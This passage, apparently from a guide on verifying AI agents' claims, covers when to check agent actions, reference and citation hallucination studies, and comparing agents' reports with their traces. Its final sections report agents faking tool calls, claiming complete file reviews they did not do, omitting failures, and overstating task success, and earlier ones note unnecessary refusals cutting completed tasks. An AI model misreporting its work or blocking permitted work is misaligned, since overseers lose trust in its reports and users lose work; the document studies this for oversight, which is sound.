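| AMV-Guard | 0% | 100% | 44.17% | 1.219 |

Checking everything was less safe than checking selectively because the "check everything" policy never compared the remaining probability of error with the loss an error would cause. It ran every reliable check its budget allowed and then proceeded, unless it had been unable to check some premise. The policy that chose its checks in advance did make the comparison, and it also had a harmful rate of 0%. So the safety seems to come mostly from this comparison, while choosing each check in light of earlier results cut the cost by a further 34%.

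The lower coverage matters less here because two thirds of the original actions in this test were harmful, so a good policy had to stop most actions. AMV-Guard allowed all the harmless ones. But the 0% counts only errors that the checks could address. When Wang and colleagues counted every harmful action, including those from bad planning, the rate with AMV-Guard was 7.03%. AMV-Guard also completed slightly fewer tasks than checking everything, 73.9% against 74.6%.

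In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the action and the evidence the same and changed only the size of the loss. AMV-Guard ran checks in none of the low-loss cases, 16% of the medium ones and 63% of the high ones. At high loss it allowed no harmful actions, while a version that ignored the loss allowed them in 64% of cases.

The results were weaker in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, where the researchers could transfer only the central decision rule. AMV-Guard had a harmful rate of 7.9% and blocked about 30% of the harmless actions. Checking everything reduced the harmful rate to 6.3%, but the agent completed only 11% of its tasks, compared with 28% under AMV-Guard and 35.5% with no checks. With only 100 tasks, the small difference in harm could easily be due to chance. The difference in completed tasks is less likely to be due to chance, and it shows how much unnecessary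 refusals can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes.

### Combining cheap and expensive checks

Often there is a quick, unreliable check, such as a model judge's score, and a slower one that people trust, such as an expert's review. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* that the best way to combine them uses two thresholds. The checker accepts the claim if the quick check's score is above the higher threshold, rejects it if the score is below the lower one, and uses the slower check in between.

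The thresholds follow from the costs of each choice. Suppose the cheap check gives a score w equal to the probability that the claim is right. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − w) times the loss from accepting a wrong claim. Rejecting it has an expected cost of w times the loss from discarding a right one. The expensive check has a fixed cost and, in this model, always gives the right answer. If the losses are 400 and 100 and the expensive check costs 20, accepting is cheapest above a score of 0.95, rejecting is cheapest below 0.2, and the expensive check is cheapest between them. If the expensive check cost 80 instead, the two thresholds would meet at 0.8 and there would be no reason to use it.

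This calculation requires the preliminary scores to be calibrated, so that 80% of claims scored 0.8 are right, for example. To be useful, the scores also need sharpness, which Kiyani and colleagues define as how often they fall near 0 or 1. If 79% of all claims are right, a check that scores every claim 0.79 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish right claims from wrong ones. Sharper scores leave fewer claims for the expert to check.

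In practice, nobody knows at the start whether the scores are calibrated. Kiyani and colleagues therefore have their system adjust the thresholds as results from the thorough check come in. It also sends a small random share of the claims it would otherwise accept or reject to the thorough check. Without these spot checks, a quick check that wrongly gave nearly every claim a high score would go undetected, because no results from the thorough check would contradict it. A factory following Deming's rule also needs spot checks, because if it inspects nothing, it can't tell when its share of bad parts has risen.

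Kiyani and colleagues tested the two-threshold method on small Sudoku puzzles, which a model solved one digit at a time. The model solved 44.2% of the puzzles with the thorough check at every step and 33.6% with only the quick check. With the two-threshold method, it solved 43.1% and used 46% fewer thorough checks. The reduction was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the quick check's scores were less decisive. There, the model solved 60% with 2 thorough checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8.

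The method limits error rates only on average. A system could keep false acceptances to 1% of wrong claims and still accept the one that leads to the loss of a database. Setting separate thresholds for claims with different potential losses would be safer. In the example above, the score needed for acceptance rises from 0.95 to 0.9995 when the loss from a wrong claim rises from 400 to 40,000.

### Checking a few steps of a coding task

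Coding agents take dozens of steps on a typical task, so checking every step adds up. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) studied which steps are worth checking. In their check, the agent proposes several possible next actions and a model chooses among them. This differs from testing a claim, but both require deciding where to use a limited number of checks.

In a preliminary study, they ran the model MiniMax-M2.7 on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues:

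| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Steps that finish the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Checking only the finishing steps solved about as many tasks as checking every step, at a little over half the cost. The differences in tasks solved are too small to rank the checking policies, because each was run only once and results without checks varied by more than a percentage point between runs. The cost figure of 1.29 for checking only the finishing steps also leaves out the model that decided which steps counted as finishing ones. The study shows fairly clearly that checking every step more than doubled the cost compared with no checks, for little or no gain in tasks solved.

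Zou and colleagues then trained a small model, SWE-Verifier, to score each proposed action and ask for alternatives only when the score was low. Over three runs, it raised the share of tasks solved from 75.5% to 77.2% while checking 3.4% of steps, at 1.09 times the baseline cost. With a different agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share rose from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost. These figures exclude the cost of running the small model. The gains are modest, not much larger than the variation between runs, but it's encouraging that they appeared with both agents.

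Checking more steps sometimes made the results worse. On a subset of 202 tasks, agents solved 68.5% with no checks, 72.3% when one version of SWE-Verifier checked 0.5% of their steps, and 67.2% when it checked all of them. An imperfect verifier does harm when it replaces a good action with a worse one, and most of an agent's routine steps are probably good already.

### Letting the agent weigh the cost

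An agent can make some of these decisions itself if it knows the relevant probabilities. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested this with a game in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The agent can look inside a box before choosing, but each look shrinks the prize by a known factor. If a look leaves 80% of the prize, the best policy is to choose a box once it is more than 80% likely to hold the prize, and otherwise to look in the most likely one. A small model, Qwen3-8B, followed the best policy in 94% of games when its instructions included the probabilities, and in 23% when they didn't. No player could work out the best policy without the probabilities, so the result mainly shows that the model can do the reasoning once it has them.

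The gains were smaller in more realistic tasks. In one, the agent had to guess a data file's format from its name, then either test the guess or run its code immediately. Agents trained on this task without explicit probabilities always tested first, however large the penalty for testing. Agents given probability estimates adapted to the penalty, but their average reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268. The method also needs to account for harm. When Wang and colleagues adapted it to ToolSandbox, it ran few checks and had a harmful rate of 63.6%, close to the rate with no checking.

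### When the losses and probabilities are uncertain

The inputs to these formulas are rarely known. An engineer may be able to say that an outage would cost "thousands", but not whether that means 2,000 or 6,000. In the worked example, the original estimates make checking the best choice for losses between 156 and 3,600. The table shows how that range changes when the true value of one input is a third of its estimate or three times its estimate.

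| Input and its estimate | Range if the true value is a third | Range if the true value is three times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the claim is wrong (0.1) | 378 to 11,600 | 81 to 933 |
| Error rate of the check (0.1) | 117 to 11,600 | 314 to 933 |
| Cost of the check (5) | 119 to 3,933 | 267 to 2,600 |
| Cost of abstaining (50) | 89 to 867 | 356 to 11,800 |

Many decisions stay the same even when the limits move a lot. For a claim with an estimated loss of 1,000, checking is best under the original figures, and it is still best if the true loss is 333 or 3,000. Three of the eight changes in the table would make abstaining the better choice, but checking anyway would be worse by at most 2. A wrong decision close to a limit does little harm because the two options are nearly equal there.

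Misestimating several inputs at once can be more serious. If the probability of error and the loss are both three times as large as estimated, checking costs 112 on average, compared with 50 for abstaining. If both are a third of their estimates, checking costs only about 1 more than proceeding. So in this example it is safer to estimate too high than too low.

Rough probabilities can still be useful. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), agents estimated whether asking the user a question was worth the interruption. The tasks ranged from guessing an animal to diagnosing an illness, and a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. In 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned confidence threshold. But the researchers had specified the value of each outcome, so the result supports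 using rough probabilities more than it supports using rough estimates of losses.

A ranking is sometimes enough to decide what to check. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies how to find one correct answer among many candidates when each check is expensive. Its method assumes only that a candidate with a higher score is no less likely to be correct. On programming problems, the method cost 5.5 times less than the cheapest equally successful fixed policy. For a list of claims, a ranking can show which to check next, but deciding when to stop still requires some idea of the loss.

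Consistent overconfidence is a bigger problem than imprecision. When Wang and colleagues gave AMV-Guard the uncorrected confidence scores attached to the agent's stored facts, it ran no checks, and 65.8% of cases ended in harm. After they corrected the scores using past results, the rate of harm fell to 0%. The probabilities should therefore come from a record of how often similar claims turned out to be wrong, not from the agent's own confidence.

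A factor of three is also too small an allowance for some losses. Suppose someone estimates a loss at 1,000 but overlooks that the command would also delete the backups, making the real loss 1,000,000. The expected loss from checking and then proceeding on a favourable result would be about 10,000, compared with 50 for abstaining. Wang and colleagues recommend documenting and auditing loss estimates that people supply by hand, because a wrong one shifts the boundary between acting and abstaining without anyone noticing. When an action can't be undone, limiting the loss is often easier than estimating it. For example, the old volume could be renamed and then deleted a month later.

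## Checking sources and citations

When an agent makes a claim about the world, it usually offers a link or a reference as evidence. The answers to six questions determine how far a reader can rely on that source. It makes sense to ask them roughly from quickest to slowest, because a source that fails a quick check doesn't need a longer one.

| Question | How to check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
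| Does the source exist? | Code opens the link or looks up the title | It may not be the work described |
| Is it the work described? | Code compares title, authors, date and version | It may be about something else |
| Is it on the subject? | A person or a model skims it | It may not make the claim |
| Does it support this exact claim? | A person or a model reads the passage | The source may be wrong or out of date |
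| Is it reliable and current? | A person looks up its date and what others say of it | Good sources also make mistakes |
| Do independent sources agree? | A person traces each one to its origin | They may share an error |

Code can check, with almost no effort, whether every source cited in a report exists and matches its citation details. Reading a source to see whether it supports a claim takes several minutes per claim, and tracing a claim to its origin can take much longer, so these two checks are mostly worth doing for critical claims.

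### Does the source exist?

Agents sometimes cite web addresses that never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the addresses that ten models and research agents gave in answer to 100 research questions. When an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of addresses failed, and 3% to 13% counted as invented. The archive is incomplete, so some of the pages counted as invented may have existed.

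If a cited page is dead, an archived copy may still settle the claim, but an invented address provides no evidence and casts doubt on the sentence attached to it. About 10% of the addresses from OpenAI's research agent failed, though most of those pages had existed. The research agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of invented addresses, at 13%.

Agents can fix most bad links themselves. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests a link and looks it up in the archive. The share of failing links fell from 16% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected. The tool also failed to classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated requests or required payment. Most of these were real pages, so a person should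 try opening an unclassified link before rejecting it.

The trace also contains the addresses that the agent's searches returned, so a reader can easily check whether a cited address is among them. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) made this comparison for real conversations. About 5% of the addresses that ChatGPT cited weren't in its search results, while all of DeepSeek's were. A missing address may be invented, or the model may have remembered a real one from training, so it is worth opening the page.

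The equivalent check for a book or paper is to look up its title in bibliographic databases. Just reading the reference is not a reliable way to spot a fake. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the fakes in medical papers fit the subject, follow the right format and name real researchers. Recognising an author is not good evidence that a reference is real, because invented references tend to name prominent ones.

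If no database is available, agreement between models is some evidence that a citation is real. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined 69,557 citations from ten models and found that accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same citation. But models that cite the same real paper may all be wrong about what it found.

### Why two counts of fake references differ

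Two large studies of invented references in scientific papers reached very different totals. Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 invented ones, as they reported in *The Lancet*. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Cornell University, estimated 146,932 in 2025 alone.

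The gap is partly due to the Cornell study also covering three collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review). But the gap is also large for PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers that both studies covered. The Cornell estimate for that archive was 8,140 in August 2025, twice what the Lancet audit found in more than three years. Most of the difference must therefore come from the methods.

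The Lancet audit looked for individual fake references, and CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how. Software retrieved the record that each reference's identifier pointed to and compared it with the reference. Mismatches then passed through several filters, and the software searched four databases for the remaining titles. It classed a reference as fabricated only if none of the databases had it.

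This procedure probably misses many fakes. *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (Practical Neurology, 2026) reports that the audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which left out 28.5 million of 125.6 million references. A paper that doesn't exist has no genuine identifier, so the references left out may well contain a larger share of fakes. The filters were also very strict. In a validation on 500 records, 91% of the audit's positive findings were correct, which implies fewer than four false alarms per million references checked. Topaz and colleagues didn't measure how many fakes the filters missed.

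In the Cornell study, Zhao and colleagues estimated the total number of fake references without deciding which ones were fake. They searched for the title of every reference in large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some genuine titles fail to match because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so the team treated the failure rate from before language models were widely used as normal and counted only the excess. In PubMed Central, the excess reached 0.27% of references by August 2025. The Lancet audit's figures for the end of 2025 work out at about 0.013% of the references checked, roughly a twentieth of the Cornell rate.

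This kind of excess includes anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022, such as a shift towards citing sources that databases don't cover. The annual total also assumes that the trend up to August continued, and the PubMed Central part comes from a 10% sample of papers. But Zhao and colleagues counted a reference as real if its title was real, even if other details were wrong, and they regard their estimate as a lower bound. It seems best to treat the Lancet count as a minimum and the Cornell figure as a rough estimate of the total.

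Both studies found fake references spread thinly over many papers. In the Lancet audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. Spot checks often miss errors this sparse. If one reference in a list of 40 is fake, checking five at random has a one in eight chance of finding it, so it is better to have code look up all 40.

### False alarms

A tool that looks up references will also flag some real ones as fake. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested 13 reference checkers and several combined systems on a benchmark of real and fake references. The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the share of each checker's flags that would be right if 2% of references were fake, a rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for conference submissions.

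| Checker | Fakes caught | Real references flagged | Flags that are right if 2% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the identifier only | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |
| Rule-based tool, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 35% |

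The models that couldn't search databases judged references from memory. With access to three databases, GPT-5.1 caught more fakes but still flagged nearly half of the real references. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although each database lacks many real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when several databases lack it or its details conflict with a record. A reference missing from only one database should go to a person as unresolved.

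The combined system in the last row follows a similar policy. A rule-based program settles the clear cases, and a model with search tools examines the rest. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat its score as an upper limit on what to expect elsewhere.

Recent papers cause further false alarms. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025, apparently because the model treated unfamiliar work as fake. The rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 barely changed, possibly because their later training data included these papers. Databases also take time to add new work, so failing to find a paper from last month is weak evidence that it is fake.

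When fake references are rare, most of the flags from even a very good checker can be wrong. Suppose a checker catches 90% of fakes and flags only 0.1% of real references, a far lower rate than that of any checker in the table. At the rate in the Lancet audit, a million references would contain about 42 fakes. The checker would flag about 38 of them along with 1,000 real references, so only about 4% of its flags would be right. If 10% of the references were fake, it would flag 90,000 fakes and 900 real references, and about 99% of its flags would be right.

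Someone checking an agent's report is probably closer to the 10% case. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which 20% to 91% of the references that models suggested were fake. Agents with web search do better, but the 3% to 13% of web addresses that Rao and colleagues found to be invented is still hundreds of times the rate in the Lancet audit. A flag in an agent's bibliography therefore deserves to be taken seriously, because it is less likely to be a false alarm than the same flag on a paper from a journal's archive.

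### Is it the work described?

A reference can also pair a real title with another paper's authors, or change a word or two of a real title. HALLMARK includes both kinds of error, and they were the hardest for almost every model to detect, because that requires exact knowledge of the record. Code that compares each field with a database entry doesn't have this problem.

Researchers disagree about whether a reference that gets a real paper's details wrong counts as fake. When Kim and colleagues treated such references as genuine, a different checker came first in their ranking. People make these mistakes too, and reviews cited in the Lancet audit found errors in about one in four references in medical journals.

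A wrong detail in a citation matters to someone about to act on a claim if it could change the answer. A misnamed conference is usually harmless, but a wrong version number in a link to a software manual could lead the reader to instructions for a different product, and an early draft of a paper may contain a result that the final version corrected.

### Does it support this exact claim?

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that fake references are the "tip of the iceberg" (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). He considers inaccurate or biased citations of real work a bigger problem. One reason they occur is that a model can cite a source without having used it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes work by van Dort and Heuss (2026), who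 found that a model's decision to cite a passage was separable from whether the statement came from it.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured how often real links fail to support a claim. They had 14 models write research reports, then checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the claim's subject, and whether it supported the claim. A model judge assessed the last two.

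For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked. In reports by the 11 proprietary models, at least 80% of citations led to a page on the right subject, but only 39% to 77% supported the claim. Later models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on support, at 77%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%.

Support also fell as the agents searched more. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as web searches, for two models:

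| Maximum tool calls | Claims supported, GPT-5.4 | Claims supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

More than 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages at every level, so these usual signs of a well-sourced report did not reveal the problem. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. Another possibility is that longer searches lead to more specific claims, which are harder to support.

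The support scores are probably too low. The judge failed claims when the evidence was absent or uncertain, not only when the source contradicted them. It received at most 5,000 characters of each page when judging the subject, and if the same limit applied to support, it would have missed any evidence further down. It also scored each source separately, so a sentence that needed two sources together could fail against each one. When several sentences came before a citation, the software applied the citation to all of them, even if it belonged only to the last. These rules were the same at every search depth, so they can't easily explain the whole decline, although longer passages before each citation could account for some of it. Model judges also have biases, and the researchers calibrated this one on only 50 to 100 reviewed judgments.

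*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared each statement with every source the system had listed, which shows when the evidence exists but the citation points to the wrong page. It tested nine search and research systems on 303 questions in August 2025. For GPT-5's research mode, 79% of citations were accurate, and 12.5% of relevant statements had no support in any listed source. For Perplexity's, 58% of citations were accurate, but 97.5% of relevant statements had no support. Perplexity's two figures are hard to reconcile, and the model judge agreed only moderately with human annotators (a correlation of 0.62), so the exact values deserve some caution.

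The results vary too much to give a single error rate, and the models tested are all older than the best ones available now. But the studies all show that a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence for the sentence it follows.

A check of whether sources support a claim should cover every part of the claim, including its conditions. The citation-checking prompt from *Dr.Credit* (2026) includes the example "A launched in 2024 and raised $10 million." If one source gives the launch date and another gives the amount raised, together they support the whole sentence. The first source alone leaves the funding claim unsupported, and a page that only discusses A's products supports neither part.

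If the agent supplies a word-for-word quotation, code can match it to the page, as in FinVerify. A person then has to read only that passage and the lines around it, because an accurate quotation can leave out a condition that follows. Judging whether the passage supports the claim is difficult even for people, and expert reviewers of research reports made mistakes in the DeepFact study.

The trace can show whether the agent saw enough of a source to support its claim. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), Chaganti found that showing a small model 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400 raised the share of supported claims from 45% to 58%. The result comes from one small model, and another model judged whether the claims were supported. It is compatible with the decline that Onweller and colleagues found, because they let agents search for more sources, while Chaganti showed the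 model more of each one. If the trace shows that an agent saw only a search excerpt, its citation is worth checking more closely.

### Where research agents introduce citation errors

Many research systems divide the work among agents. A searcher finds pages and extracts passages, a researcher turns them into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Evidence can get lost at each step. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested three open systems by comparing each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, to find statements the material didn't support and citations that were missing or incomplete.

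In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, 4% of the passages copied from single pages had errors. Errors appeared in 62% of sentences in summaries that combined several pages, 71% in the researcher's notes and 31% in the orchestrator's text. In the other two systems, agents that worked from one document at a time also made the fewest errors. This suggests that a model checking citations should get one claim at a time, with only the sources cited for that claim.

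Hirsch and colleagues then traced errors in the final reports back to their origin. In AI-Q, 85% of them began with the orchestrator, even though it made fewer errors per sentence than the researcher. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation problems, such as a source that was in the notes but missing from the report. The method may exaggerate the orchestrator's share because it works backward from the final report and stops at the first error it finds, so a dropped citation can hide an earlier mistake in the notes. The model judge also matched human verdicts on only 76% of 50 sentences.

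Replacing the researcher's notes with the original passages seemed to help, as did telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each change raised the share of claims with supporting citations from about 65% to 70%. That gain is uncertain because there were only 50 questions and the standard errors were three to four points, but using the original passages also raised citation precision from 88% to 94%. Readers can likewise check important claims against the original pages instead of the agent's notes.

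### Is the source reliable and current?

A source can support a claim and still be wrong. Peer review offers limited protection, even against easily found errors such as fake references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and estimated that 85% of the fake references remained. At the time of the Lancet audit, publishers had taken no action on 98% of the affected papers.

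People disagree about how much a fake reference should count against a paper. In a commentary on the audit, two former editors of medical journals argued for retracting any paper that contains one. Topaz told Retraction Watch that retraction is right when the fake references are central to the conclusions, as they may be in one paper where 18 of 30 references were fake. When they are incidental, he said, a correction may be enough. Topaz's distinction seems more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a particular finding. If the finding comes from the paper's own data, a fake reference in the introduction doesn't refute it, though it does suggest carelessness. If the paper is a review and the finding comes from the fake reference, nothing supports it. In the audit, review articles had a 57% higher rate of fake references than other papers.

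Readers can learn more about an unfamiliar source by leaving it and searching for what others say about it, a habit of professional fact-checkers known as lateral reading. For example, news summaries of the Lancet audit mostly repeat its results, but Retraction Watch also asked outside researchers for their views. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces medical reviews, said that the audit lacked "considerable details about the methods". A reader who knows this will probably treat the exact count with more caution. The same search should cover corrections, retractions and newer versions. For software, the release notes and the list of known problems may be more current than the manual.

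### Do independent sources agree?

Ten sources that copied a figure from the same place provide only one piece of evidence for it. For example, CIDRAP, Practical Neurology and The Decoder all report that the Lancet audit found 4,046 fake references, while Retraction Watch gives 4,406. All four got the figure from the audit, so agreement among them can show only that they copied it correctly. Columbia's own announcement, *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), gives 4,046, so that is the number the researchers reported, but their count could still be wrong.

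The Cornell study is much better evidence on that question because a different team used a different method. It confirms that fake references increased sharply from 2024, but it doesn't confirm how many there are. Still, the two studies aren't fully independent, since both used PubMed Central, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.

A reader can trace a claim by following each source's own citation back to whoever made the measurement or wrote the rule. The original table or data is the best thing to check, because even a paper's own summary of its results can be wrong. *DeepTRACE*, for example, gives the citation accuracy of Gemini's research mode as 50.3% in its results table and 40.3% in its text.

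Repeated citation can even make a nonexistent source appear real. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that other papers had cited but nobody could trace to a real publication. Their method accepted a title as real if several papers cited it, so it would have missed a fake that enough papers had cited. A copy of a work is therefore stronger evidence that it exists than a long list of papers citing it.

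Sources may also agree because the agent looked only for ones that did. *DeepTRACE* asked research systems leading questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. Depending on the system, 55% to 95% of the answers gave only one side. Asking the opposite question in a new session is an easy way to find evidence the first search missed.

### The first claim in the upgrade plan

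The database upgrade plan begins, "The vendor's documentation says version 9 reads version 8 files", followed by a link. An engineer opens the link. The page loads, is on the vendor's site, covers version 9 and has a section on files from older versions. The citation has now passed the checks that can be done with code or a quick glance.

The engineer then reads the section, which says that version 9 reads version 8 files and, two lines later, that a conversion must rewrite them first. The agent's sentence leaves out this condition, so the source supports only part of what a reader would take the sentence to mean. The entry in the list of claims should say that version 9 reads version 8 files only after a conversion.

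The vendor is the right authority on its own product, but the engineer still checks the page's date and the latest release notes. The engineer also searches the web and finds three blog posts with the same claim in nearly the same wording. They add little, since they were probably copied from the documentation. A fourth post is more useful because its writer converted a version 8 database and recorded how long it took.

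The conversion adds to the downtime, and the engineer also needs to know whether version 8 can still read the files afterwards, in case the company has to go back to it. The engineer may find a general answer in the documentation, but only the pilot on a copy of the company's own files can show how they will behave.

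## Checking an agent's report of its own work

An agent writes its final report after the work ends, and nothing ensures that it matches what happened. The trace is better evidence because the harness records each tool call as it runs.

The trace can be trusted this way only if the agent can't alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR studied agents that expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts, and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The harness should therefore store the trace where the agent can't write to it. A log that the agent keeps of its own work is part of its report and needs the same checks.

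### Comparing a report with the trace

1. List every action the agent reports, including those implied by words such as "verified" and "done".
2. Find the tool call that would have produced each one, and read its output as well as the command.
3. Compare the scope. The agent may have opened some of the files, or only the top of each file.
4. Compare the version. The result should come from the same version of the code or system that the report describes.
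5. Compare the time. A test that ran before the last edit is weak evidence about the final code.
6. Mark each action as supported, contradicted or without a record.

Code can do much of this for file lists and timestamps, so it takes little effort. Version and time are easy to overlook because the agent often did do the work, but on something else. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents, then compared 61 final reports with the records. Nine reports contained claims of completion that the records contradicted. In four of those, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. In one run, the agent described improvements from its fourth round of work, although the delivered version came from the third.

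All nine reports claimed the work was complete. None of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. The numbers are small, but they suggest first checking the reports that claim full success.

The procedure can't find problems that the report leaves out. A reviewer should therefore also search the trace for failed commands, workarounds and warnings, and check whether the report explains them. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents' reports omit. They asked a model 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks. It scored 52% when it had only the agents' reports, 74% with everything visible in the terminal and 93% with the full record. In one task, the agent discovered that changing a password could later cause a server error on another device, but its progress reports didn't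 convey this.

Some questions concerned details that no supervisor would need, but the gap between the reports and the full record was still 36 points on a sample of questions that two models both judged relevant to supervision. The agents scored 94% when asked directly, so the information was available to anyone who knew what to ask.

### OverclaimBench: claiming to have read everything

OverclaimBench, built by Smyth and colleagues, uses code to measure which files an agent has read. Its five tasks ask for a security audit, an infrastructure review, a decision on a software release, a check of mathematical proofs and a plan based on a software team's backlog. Each involves between 100 and 519 files. Every commercial model tested could fit all the files for a task in its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so lack of space can't explain why it skipped a file. The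 prompts put no pressure on the agents and asked them to describe the scope of their review. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

The coverage rule was lenient. A file counted as "touched" if a tool call returned at least one line that appeared in no other file, even in a search result, though a filename alone didn't count. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. The final response was misleading in 80.4% of those runs. It falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of them and didn't disclose the gap in 27.5%. The rate of misleading responses ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

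In one release check, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules, "not a sample", after opening 175. Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to have read 240 proofs in full after opening one. Omissions can be harder to spot. GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them. Compiling a file doesn't show the model its contents.

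A model judge sorted the reports into these groups, and code measured the coverage. When Smyth and colleagues repeated each judgment eight times, all eight agreed in 91% of cases, and most disagreements were about whether a misleading report was a false claim or an omission. The main result therefore doesn't depend much on chance variation in the judge.

To see whether the gaps mattered, the researchers had planted one to four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. They confirmed beforehand that a model could find each defect when given only the relevant files.

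| What the agent did | Planted defects it missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Left files untouched and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 76.8% |

Runs that falsely claimed a complete review thus missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of runs that touched every file. The unread files explain most of the difference. Agents reported 83% of defects when all the evidence had reached their context, and 2% when any of it was missing. Agents that admitted they hadn't read everything missed the most defects, partly because many of those runs involved the proofs, where defects were hard to find. But their readers knew that someone still had to check the remaining files.

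An agent can also read a file without checking it. When the researchers gave a model a single flawed proof, some runs restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. A trace can show that the model received the text, but not that the model examined it.

The rates apply to long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce false claims, so agents probably overclaim less on short jobs.

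### False claims in everyday work reports

Yang and colleagues studied real sessions that developers had chosen to share. Of 435 work reports, 37.24% contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that was false or went beyond the agent's evidence. Fifty-seven reports contained three or more.

To learn what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims that the agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them, and sorted these claims into four categories. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.

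| Category | Share | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent added four to-do files to a folder of six and reported a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent named one audio component as the cause of a silence, though nothing it had observed isolated that component |
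| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was in a set of changes that had gone into the main code an hour before the fix existed |

The agents had done real work in all four cases, so a reviewer looking for signs of activity would have found them. The shares cover errors that a user noticed and the agent conceded. Unnoticed errors may be of different kinds.

Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were 3 messages and 5.6 minutes, so a few difficult cases raised the averages. These figures leave out the time the user spent reading and thinking, and any harm done before someone noticed the error, so they are best treated as a minimum estimate of the loss from a false report.

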